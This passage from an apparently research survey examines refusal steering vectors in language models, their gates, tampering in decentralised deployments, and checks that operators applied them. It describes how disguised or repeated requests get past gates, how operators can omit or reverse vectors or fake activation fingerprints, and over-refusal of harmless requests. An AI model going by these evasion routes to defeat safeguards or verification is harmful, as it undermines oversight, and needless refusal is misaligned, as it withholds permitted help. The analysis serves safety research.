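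The gate's reported accuracy illustrates the base-rate problem. On Llama, 95.9% of the prompts that opened the gate were harmful. But about 39% of all test prompts were harmful, which implies that the gate opened on about 2.1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 3.5% of openings would be correct. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 12%. The gate also stayed closed for 23.5% of harmful prompts on Llama and 19.4% on Qwen. Kwon and colleagues accept these misses to reduce false alarms. Using only the last layer would have caught 88.8% of harmful prompts on Llama, but a larger share of the openings would have been mistaken.

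ALTSTEER mostly steers requests that the model was already inclined to refuse, so on its own it is the wrong tool for a developer who wants more refusals.

### Refusal steering in reasoning models

All of these methods were developed on models that answer straight away. Many current models first write a long chain of reasoning, which gives them many more tokens in which to move towards or away from a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in one such model depends on the written reasoning as well as the activations, so a single direction controls it less completely.

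The best evidence on inducing refusal in reasoning models comes from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell's *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). They first fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts, each containing a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The training made the model's activations for the disguised version match the original model's activations for the plain one, but only at the last few tokens before the reasoning begins. A model that refuses the plain request should then refuse the disguised one too.

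The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations at those tokens from the trained model's and averaged the differences to get a direction for each layer. They added these directions to the original model without a gate.

| Model | Coefficient | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0% | 56.1% |
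| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2% | No usable result |

The results for Qwen3-8B show that a vector can be fairly selective without a gate, at least at moderate strength. But refusing every jailbreak meant also refusing a fifth of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than one refusal in 200 would be correct. The 0.0% refusal rate on harmless prompts at a coefficient of 5 comes from fewer than 100 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 3.8%. The vector only partly worked in the other three model families. Phi-4 also left some replies empty, which makes its figures less certain, and the Gemma model did the same at higher coefficients. Shah and colleagues suspect that better settings for each model would help.

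The fine-tuned models were much more reliable than the steered ones. The researchers tested each model by training a separate attacking model against it. The attackers succeeded on all the test requests with the original Qwen3-8B and on none with the fine-tuned version, though fine-tuning also lowered its MMLU score from 80.3% to 75.0%. With Gemma, fine-tuning reduced the attackers' success rate from 88% to 33%. The fine-tuned models also refused at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced their reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance. This suggests that the models are set to refuse before they start to reason.

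Shah and colleagues did not run the learning attackers against the steered models, so the table gives little evidence of how well those models would resist a determined opponent. A developer also has to fine-tune a model to get this vector, and would then usually do better to deploy the fine-tuned model. The vector is mainly useful to someone who wants to switch the protection off or adjust it.

### Requests that get past the gate

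Gates depend on examples of harm, so they may miss new kinds of harm that don't resemble those examples. Lee, Padhi and colleagues found that adding more training prompts of the same kind soon stopped improving CAST's performance. They suggest that the limit is how well the model itself represents the concept being detected. Kwon and colleagues tested another gate, Latent Guard, which compares a prompt with typical harmful and harmless ones. It classified many harmful prompts as harmless when they came from collections its makers hadn't used.

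An operator can avoid this for a model with a narrow purpose by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues reversed a condition so that a model would answer on only one topic, it also refused requests from four categories that weren't used to make the vectors, including gambling and malware. The method worked better for topics that differ sharply from everything else. It isn't an option for a general assistant, which has to answer questions on almost anything.

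Disguised requests are harder to catch because someone has worded them to get past the gate. A disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model will often make its activations look harmless too, and the gate uses only the activations. On Llama, AlphaSteer resisted at least 92% of attempts for each of six kinds of jailbreak, but only 63% for the seventh. The disguise doesn't have to be elaborate, since the variants in *PatchBench* were mostly rewordings, translations and spelling mistakes. ALTSTEER's gate has a particular weakness because the signal that opens it disappears when a disguise removes the model's inclination to refuse.

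People can also retry a request after the model refuses it. In *PatchBench*, models steered with AlphaSteer refused at most 92.5% of harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 7.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 54% chance of producing at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may fail every time, but a refusal rate measured on single prompts still overstates the protection against a persistent person. An operator could recover some of that protection by limiting repeated attempts after a refusal.

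The hardest case for a gate is harm spread over many harmless steps. A list of a company's staff, an email in its director's style and a payment form are all ordinary requests, but together they can make up a fraud. A gate that lets each one through is working correctly, because none of them is harmful by itself. CAST's software tests only the prompt, before the model starts its reply, so it would also miss harm that first appears in the reply.

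Kwon and colleagues come closest to testing longer conversations. They put a harmless question on a related topic, and the model's answer to it, before each of 200 harmful requests. The gate opened for 89.5% of these requests, compared with 93.0% when they came alone. But the final request was still openly harmful, so the test doesn't show what happens when no single message is openly harmful.

An operator could keep a running score over a whole conversation and open the gate when enough mildly suspicious requests add up. This would cause more false refusals, because a long, innocent conversation about security or medicine would also build up a high score. It would also work only within one conversation, so it would miss someone who splits an unsafe request into parts and takes each part to a different operator.

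## Whether a steered refusal expresses a value

Suppose someone asks a model how to secretly read an ex-girlfriend's email, and the model refuses. It may simply tend to refuse requests like this one. It may also recognise that the request could hurt someone, and it may have a value, such as respect for privacy, that would affect its choices in other situations. Counting refusals can't show which of these is present.

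The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory many researchers in this area use, defines values as motivational goals that shape behaviour, as *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) explains. A value should therefore make a difference even where there is nothing to refuse. To look for one, a researcher could give the model three tasks:

| Task | Only a tendency to refuse | Only recognition of harm | A value of privacy |
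|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to read the ex-girlfriend's email | Refuses | Explains how | Refuses |
| Judge whether that request could harm anyone | May get it wrong | Answers yes | Answers yes |
| Design password recovery for a small email service | Lets users reset a password by naming their first pet | Does the same | Avoids questions that a former partner could answer |

The design task never mentions former partners, so nothing in it calls for a refusal. One good design wouldn't prove much, since the model may only have learned standard security practice. The researcher would have to make privacy conflict with another goal, for example by asking for the cheapest possible system, and try many other tasks where privacy matters. A model that values privacy should also help the ex-girlfriend lock an intruder out of her account. A model that only tends to refuse might turn her down, because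 her request uses words similar to those in the requests it refuses.

### Refusing without judging the request harmful

Models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, even if the model went on to accept it, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

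A harmfulness vector taken at the end of the instruction made models refuse harmless instructions, just as a refusal vector does. To test whether the two vectors work differently, the researchers added a question after each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector generally left it at "No". The refusal vector apparently makes a model decline a request that it still classes as harmless.

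This test has a weakness, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal vector may have pushed the model towards that word even if it also changed the model's judgement. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing at all. The researchers replied that the vector's effect may be shallower than a true refusal and that it may directly elicit refusal tokens. Asking whether the request is safe, so that "No" would mean harmful, would help to show whether the answer reflects the model's judgement or only a push towards "No".

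The evidence that models can recognize harm without refusing is stronger. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, and the harm signal also persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build Latent Guard, the gate that Kwon and colleagues later found unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of harm. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and uses fine-tuning to link them.

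*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that, across 15 models, harm signals like this one detected harm no better than the models' own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. It also cites an argument that a difference of means at the end of the instruction may partly track particular words. If so, a model could class the email request as harmful because of the phrase "without her finding out", even if it represented little of what makes the request wrong.

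### Eleven vectors with much the same effect

If refusal vectors carried values, a vector made from refusals of hate speech should make a model refuse different things from one made from refusals of legal advice. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made vectors from 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Many pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were different. They then steered each model with each vector on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones.

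The table gives some of the results for Llama.

| Vector made from | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Typical manner of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Moral judgement or a disclaimer |
| Questions with no definite answer | 97% | 93% | Says the task is impossible |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 88% | 85% | Stresses that it isn't human |
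| Incomplete requests | 65% | 70% | Brief confusion |

The vectors changed how the model refused much more than they changed which requests it refused. At these strengths, several vectors made it refuse nearly everything, which would hide any selectivity, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths. Joad and colleagues got a similar result by steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts. When steered with features from refusals to assist crimes, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 98% of the harmless ones.

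Removing directions had more varied effects. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the other categories, such as incomplete requests. Removing a direction made from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly. The models therefore seem to have a shared core of refusal features, plus others that depend on the subject and style.

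*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that the direction for refusing harmful requests was consistent across tasks. But the activations for requests the model mistakenly refused lay among those for requests it answered. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse a request without treating it as harmful.

### The reason comes after the refusal

A refusal usually includes a reason, but the September 2026 study *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* gives grounds for caution about treating that reason as the model's motive. The study uses 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, the model should refuse one question because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. The other two are answerable versions of these. For example, the first two questions might ask for the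 phone numbers of an invented person and a real private individual, while the answerable versions ask for numbers that are public.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that they had fine-tuned on both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for answerable questions from those for refused ones to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

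The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply only in the last layers. The direction they share makes words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less so. The difference between them separates words about what is available or known from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

They also steered with only the part of each direction that the other lacks. On one matched pair of questions, the knowledge part made the refusal sound more like a lack of information, and the safety part made it sound more like a safety concern. They give only this example and don't report how often the method works. If it works generally, an operator can change the reason a model states for refusing without changing the request, so the stated reason is weak evidence that the refusal expresses a value. The model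 that refused to list the benefits of yoga also gave a reason, although a vector caused that refusal.

### Where the studies disagree

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa found much less overlap in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026). They compared three grounds for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, and a conflict with human values, meaning a harmful request. They made each vector from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed only in the part that should make the model decline. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the most effective vectors had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19. This is still above chance, since two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

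Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The September study kept only questions that all six models refused or answered as intended, so its directions reflect a change from answering to refusing. Qwen3-4B answered some of the questions about fictional things, so the vector for those questions may partly represent an unfamiliar name. Itai and colleagues also compared vectors from different layers, while the September study reported the layer with the highest agreement. Neither cosine is a general measure of how much the two kinds of refusal share.

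Even a small overlap had visible effects. Qwen3-4B initially said it didn't recall a fictional character in a real film. When the researchers subtracted the "human values" vector, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Using such a vector to reduce unnecessary refusals may therefore make the model invent facts. The example is also a reason to treat the label "human values" with caution, because it isn't obvious that subtracting a value should affect whether a model admits ignorance. Itai and colleagues leave open what their directions mean.

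The October 2026 study *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* also examines a kind of refusal unrelated to harm. In one case, the researchers told Qwen2.5-3B to refuse every request, and it declined to compare nuclear fission with fusion. They tested this model and Llama 3.1 8B with one, two, three and five directions at a time. They considered control reliable only if adding the directions caused refusals, removing them stopped refusals, and the text stayed coherent.

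When the researchers told a model to refuse everything, removing the direction that controls safety refusals did little to stop it. Removing five directions derived from ordinary refusals was also ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it damaged the text. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers took the safety directions from prompts and the others from finished answers. Still, the result matches Joad and colleagues' finding that removing the safety direction leaves other refusals in place. A model can evidently refuse by following an instruction, without judging whether the request is harmful.

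### Where a refusal vector acts

*What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. About 10% of the connections between a model's components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Vectors made in three different ways acted through largely the same connections, although the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

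Cheng and colleagues then tested which part of attention matters for steering. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and attention values determine what information it takes from them. At each step, they ran the model without steering, saved the scores or the values, and froze them at those settings in the steered run. Freezing the scores weakened steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64%. When steered, Llama answered 3% of harmless requests with nothing frozen, 14% with frozen scores, and 99% with frozen values.

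The vector therefore has little effect on which parts of a request the model draws on, and mostly changes the information that passes through. This fits the idea that steering adds a refusal without making the model reassess the request, but doesn't prove that idea, because an unsteered model may already attend to the relevant words.

The study also links parts of the steering effect to words, including "forbidding", "safety" and "malignant". Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that harm and refusal are intertwined, whereas Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two. They could both be right, because a vector made by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones can pick up both concepts even if the model also represents them separately. The words are weak evidence at best, because the researchers selected them from longer lists.

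Whether a gated refusal vector expresses a value depends more on how it is used than on what it contains. On the password recovery task, the gate should stay closed, so the vector isn't applied and can't make the design more private. If the gate opens by mistake, or there is no gate, the model may refuse this harmless task. The vector can make the model decline the email request, but any concern for privacy in the password recovery design has to come from the rest of the model.

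### Calcagni's objection and a narrower list

One response is to add vectors for ethical traits as well. Calcagni left these out, as he did refusal, because he thinks ethical, legal and caretaking traits, among others, conflict with his twelve traits and often with each other. His examples include a model that withholds a recipe because cooking can cause cuts and burns, one that can't act because two laws conflict, and one that decides to end all life painlessly to minimise suffering. He claims only that these cases are possible, not that they are realistic. He adds that people struggle to agree on ethics and that any consensus shifts over time, so a model may interpret an ethical trait in ways nobody intended.

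A developer doesn't need a complete ethics to make a model refuse a few things that almost everyone condemns, such as giving instructions for making nerve agents. A narrow list of refusals avoids much of the conflict between rules, because a model can obey every rule against producing certain text by declining. Duties to act can conflict, as when one law requires a disclosure and another forbids it. The list conflicts mainly with Calcagni's Dependable trait, which he already ranks last, so a developer could put the list above it.

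People who accept the rule about nerve agents may still disagree about borderline requests, such as a historian asking how a terrorist group made one, or an inspector asking which chemical purchases should raise suspicion. A doctor who asks how to treat exposure should get an answer, but a crude gate might block it. Someone still has to decide where these boundaries lie, but the narrow list is real progress because people have to settle only a few boundaries, rather than which ethics to adopt.

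A refusal vector can't distinguish between the kinds of request a model should and shouldn't refuse. Joad and colleagues derived vectors from different categories of refusal, and each vector raised refusals of all kinds of request. The list of what to refuse therefore has to be built into the test that decides when to apply the vector. This may be possible, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A developer could try a separate harm test for each item on the list and use one refusal vector for all of them.

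The list would also fail to address most ordinary conflicts between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, sampled 10,000 opening requests from real conversations with chatbots. Among the requests for personal advice, 25% involved a tension between values, such as between ambition and loyalty. Refusing to answer would rarely help the people asking.

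### Steering towards named values

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence, for example, is near universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature. Researchers can use this arrangement to test whether a vector captures more than a few phrases, because steering towards one value should also affect its neighbours and opposites.

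Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, did this for 20 values, using about 26,000 questions with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral. If two values are $k$ steps apart on the circle, the theory predicts that the similarity between their vectors should follow

$$\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

since 20 equal steps make a full circle. Neighbours should have a similarity of about 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites −1. The researchers compared the predicted ranking of all pairs with the real one. For difference-of-means vectors in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.46. In the version trained to follow instructions it was only 0.24, which matters because most people use models of that kind.

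Vectors optimised directly to produce the desired answers had almost no such structure, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.12 in the base model. Yet they steered the target value about as well as the other vectors did. A vector can therefore make a model pick "benevolent" answers without affecting related values in the way the theory predicts.

Steering towards one value with difference-of-means vectors tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average ease of steering each value, so "lower" means lower than those averages would predict. They recorded which of two answers the model picked, so steering changed its choices as well as its wording. But picking a written answer has no consequences, which makes the test more like a questionnaire than a task such as designing a password system.

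Poole and Jahanbakhsh studied freely written advice from Llama 3.1 8B. They took the value profiles of 152 people from a survey and steered each answer towards the two values most relevant to that person and situation. A judge model then rated the values each answer expressed. The table shows how well the order of those ratings matched the person's own priorities (1 is a perfect match) and how logical another judge found the advice.

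| Method | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt naming the relevant values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |

Steering helped, but a prompt alone did slightly better and damaged the reasoning less. Both methods worked worst for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the model's training favours caution and concern for others. In a separate check, people rated the target values as only slightly more prominent with the prompt than without it (4.62 versus 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 6), and they didn't rate any steered answers.

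Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they aimed to change the values expressed in the answers, not to predict what users would choose. They didn't test what the model would do. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) notes a similar gap in earlier studies, which used prompts based on Schwartz's theory to improve models' value profiles or writing style without checking whether the models behaved accordingly.

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector comes closest to a value that changed a decision, because it made a model give away more money in a game. But the game involved only one kind of choice, and their forgiveness vector made the model's words warmer and its payment smaller. The studies of named values show that steering can change which values a model's answers express, and sometimes shifts related values in a sensible pattern. None of them shows that a vector gives a model a value that guides its choices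 across different tasks.

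## Refusals in a model that no single party controls

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can keep a refusal vector switched on for every user. In a decentralised model, many operators decide separately whether to apply the vector, and some may not want to. The way the operators share the model determines what an unwilling operator can do and whether anyone would find out.

### Three ways of sharing a model

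Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a complete copy, and the company that published the weights can't recall them. One recent open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's staged release, in which vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings before Z.AI published the weights.

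People can also run one model together by splitting its layers among their machines. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this with volunteers' graphics cards. For each request, the software picks a fast chain of machines that covers every layer once, sometimes combining layers from different copies of the model. Each machine passes its activations to the next. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes a newer system that compresses these activations without losing information, so a control vector that one machine adds would reach the next one intact.

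In a jointly trained model, many parties produce the weights as well. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B over the internet in 40 days. The model was split into seven stages of consecutive layers, and each worker held one stage. Separate programs called trainers carried the activations between stages but held no weights, so no contributor had the whole model. The run wasn't fully decentralised, because Pluralis Research, which organised it, ran the first and last stages itself. Contributors could join only the middle stages, where refusal vectors usually work best.

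| | Open weights | One model split among machines | Jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the activations? | The operator | Each machine, for its own layers | Each worker, for its own stage, and the trainers between stages |
| Who would add the vector? | The operator | The machine that holds the steering layer | Workers on that stage, or whoever runs the finished model |
| Who could leave it out? | The operator | The owner of that machine | Any of those workers, or whoever runs the finished model |
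| Who would notice? | Nobody else | Probably nobody, unless someone checks the computation | Perhaps whoever combines the workers' weights |

During joint training, workers with the same stage regularly average their weights, so if one worker omits the refusal vector, the vector becomes slightly weaker in every copy instead of missing from one machine. For example, if 19 of 20 equally weighted workers store the vector as a bias in their stage, averaging leaves every copy with the vector at 95% of its intended strength. But a hostile twentieth worker could store −19 times the vector and cancel it completely. In Agora, Pluralis's own machines do the averaging and could look for such an outlier. Later training might also undo the vector, so it would be safer to add one at the end of training.

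Whether control stays shared after training depends on what the parties do with the weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by peers who could join and leave freely. Its developers released the weights openly, so its operators have the same freedom as operators of GLM-5.3.

### What a vector offers willing operators

Many operators have good reasons to want refusals. A school that runs a model for its pupils controls the activations, while the pupils see only text. The pupils therefore can't remove a refusal vector that the school adds, just as a company's customers couldn't remove one that the company added.

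For an operator like this, a vector is easy to adopt. A vector for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers for each layer it steers, which take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. The operator doesn't have to retrain anything and can switch the vector off if it causes trouble. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't send a fix to every copy and has to hope that other people install it. People may be more willing to install a small file than a new model.

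Operators can also check a vector before they use it. Nobody can tell what it does by reading the numbers, but if its makers publish their prompts, layer and coefficient, an operator can extract the vector again and compare the result with the original. The operator can then test the vector and its gate on the kinds of request that users send.

The main drawback is that somebody has to make a vector for each model. An old vector sometimes keeps working after fine-tuning, but a community that runs several models in many versions still has to test each version.

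### Why a vector doesn't bind an unwilling operator

An unwilling operator can leave the vector out or reverse it, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that such simple arithmetic is enough to bypass a model's safety training. Other safeguards are vulnerable too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users with access to a model can trivially disable any safeguard outside it, such as a filter on its inputs or outputs.

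People can also easily remove refusals from open-weight models. By May 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Storing the vector as a bias therefore keeps people from leaving it out by accident, but they can still remove it deliberately.

The effect of a few unwilling operators depends on who chooses the machine that handles each request. Suppose a network routes 100,000 requests at random among equally busy machines, and 5% of the machines omit the vector. About 5,000 requests then go unsteered. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, only about five of the unsteered requests are harmful, and the model may still refuse some of those because of its training.

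But people can try again. After $n$ attempts with random routing, the chance of having reached at least one machine without the vector is

$$1-0.95^n$$

which is about 40% after ten attempts. If all 100 people with harmful requests tried ten times, about 40 of them would get through to an unsteered machine. If they could choose their machine, all 100 could. Steering 95% of requests is therefore worth much less when a single answer could do serious harm.

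In a split model, the 5,000 figure assumes that one machine in each chain adds the vector. A network could instead steer at four layers on four different machines. If each machine independently has a 5% chance of omitting its vector, about 81,450 of the 100,000 requests get all four vectors, and on average fewer than one gets no vector. Steering at four layers would help if two or three vectors were enough to cause a refusal, but it would fail if one person owned many of the machines. A later machine could also subtract the vector. The machine with the last layer computes the probabilities for the next token, so its operator could replace a refusal with any other text.

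### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

When operators can remove a safeguard, developers can train the model to make removal harder. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of such training. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching for the best settings each time, and counted only results that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmfulness score of its answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

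Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had strengthened, including one trained to keep refusing when its refusal direction is missing, and these failed too. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best have lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested them. Some developers now use these methods in released models, though according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) their effect on real misuse remains uncertain.

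Newer defences change how the model represents refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in several rounds, so that refusal no longer depends on any single direction. *INSEP* (2026) makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, which makes that direction less useful to an attacker.

INSEP's approach could cause problems for gated steering, because gating depends on a measurable difference between harmful and harmless requests. A developer who hardened a model this way might have to find another direction for the gate to measure, and an attacker might then find that direction too.

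All of these defences protect refusals that the model has learned. They can't protect a vector that the software adds at run time, because an operator can leave it out without changing the weights. A developer could store a control vector in the weights and then harden the model against tampering, but *TamperBench* doesn't include a defence of this kind.

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as methods applied after training did. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole technical fields but not for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions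 if someone puts the relevant textbook in the prompt. But filtering complements a refusal vector because it limits what the model knows even when an operator leaves the vector out.

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model's refusals either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the underlying weakness, because companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model expose its refusals to the same kind of attack.

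### Models that nobody can take away

A developer could release most of a model's layers and keep the rest on a server, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call split deployment. If the steering layer were on the server, users couldn't run the model without the vector. They might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though, and attackers have found this easy when the private part is small. The developer would also control the model again, so it would no longer be decentralised.

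*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get the same protection without a central owner. Participants each hold one part of the model. From time to time, neighbouring parts change the coordinates in which they exchange activations. The changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but parts copied before and after a change don't fit together. Someone who collected every part at different times would therefore have a broken model. In tests on a small Llama model, repairing such a copy took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch.

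A fixed control vector would also stop working. Suppose a vector of (1, 0) pushes towards refusal, and a change of coordinates turns every (1, 0) into (0, 1). The old vector would then push at right angles to the intended direction. The machine applying the vector would have to transform both the vector and its own weights at every change. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small models with almost no effect on the models' output, but they simulated the network on a single machine and didn't test steering.

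This design would stop people from taking the model away and running it without the vector, although the owner of the machine with the steering layer could still leave the vector out. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the design also prevents safety evaluations and content moderation, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together.

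### Checking that a machine applied the vector

A network could let any machine join and then check its work. This is currently difficult because, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out, users of a remote model see its text but almost none of its activations. Several methods would give them more evidence to check.

With *TOPLOC* (2025), a machine sends a short fingerprint of its final activations along with the text, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the result with the fingerprint. In its developers' tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report that TOPLOC misses smaller changes, such as some forms of quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money).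 *VeriLLM* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that someone trustworthy has to re-run the computation.

Fingerprints of activations show that a text and a set of activations match, but not that the steered model generated the text. An operator could therefore get around a refusal by generating a harmful answer without the vector, running the steered model over the finished answer, and submitting the activations from that second run, whose fingerprint would match the text.

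Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole by checking the choice of tokens. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the machine and the checker start from the same random seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. Where they differ, the checker computes

$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

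$t^*$ is the token the machine reported, $\hat t$ is the one the checker would have chosen, $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its noise, and $T$ controls how much the noise counts. Suppose the steered model should start with "Sorry", which has a total of 9, but the machine reports "Sure", which has a total of 6 in the checker's copy, so the gap is 3. Honest machines differ slightly in their arithmetic, but over 98% of their tokens matched the checker's exactly, so large gaps stand out.

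This method identified a common form of quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The researchers also tested it on wrong sampling settings and simulated software bugs, but not on missing control vectors. It should detect a missing vector, provided the checker's copy of the model includes that vector, because turning a refusal into an answer changes far more tokens than quantization does.

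A gated vector is harder to check because it has no effect on requests that don't open the gate. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a checker re-runs a random 1%. If the gate opens only for the ten harmful requests, the checker has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of them. If the gate also opens by mistake for 2.2% of the harmless requests, it opens for about 230 requests in total, and the chance of picking at least one of those rises to about 90%. A more precise gate therefore makes it harder to catch an operator who leaves the vector out. The checker can solve this by sending harmful test requests, as long as the operator can't recognise them as tests.

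Clients can also check for the vector with less computation by recomputing only the block of layers where it is added. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that records the activations at the boundaries between blocks, so that a client can recompute some blocks without the rest. If a machine omits the vector, only the block with the steering layer fails the check, because the later blocks correctly process the unsteered activations they receive. A client who always recomputes the steering block would therefore catch the omission, while one who picks one of eight blocks at random would miss it seven times out of eight.

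The newest cryptographic method has the same limitation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets a machine prove that it followed a published configuration without revealing its weights, and the checker doesn't have to re-run anything. The proof covers a random sample of the computation, and steps that need more computation are more likely to be sampled. The method is still slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics card.

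By default, Song's method accepts a response if less than half of the computation is wrong, with each part weighted by the compute it takes. Adding a vector takes almost no compute, and even the whole steering layer is only about 3% of a 32-layer model, so an omission would probably pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and probably still wouldn't catch the omission. Song designed the method to catch providers who cut costs by using a smaller model, quantizing it or skipping layers. He doesn't list leaving out a refusal vector, which saves the operator no money and so must have another motive.

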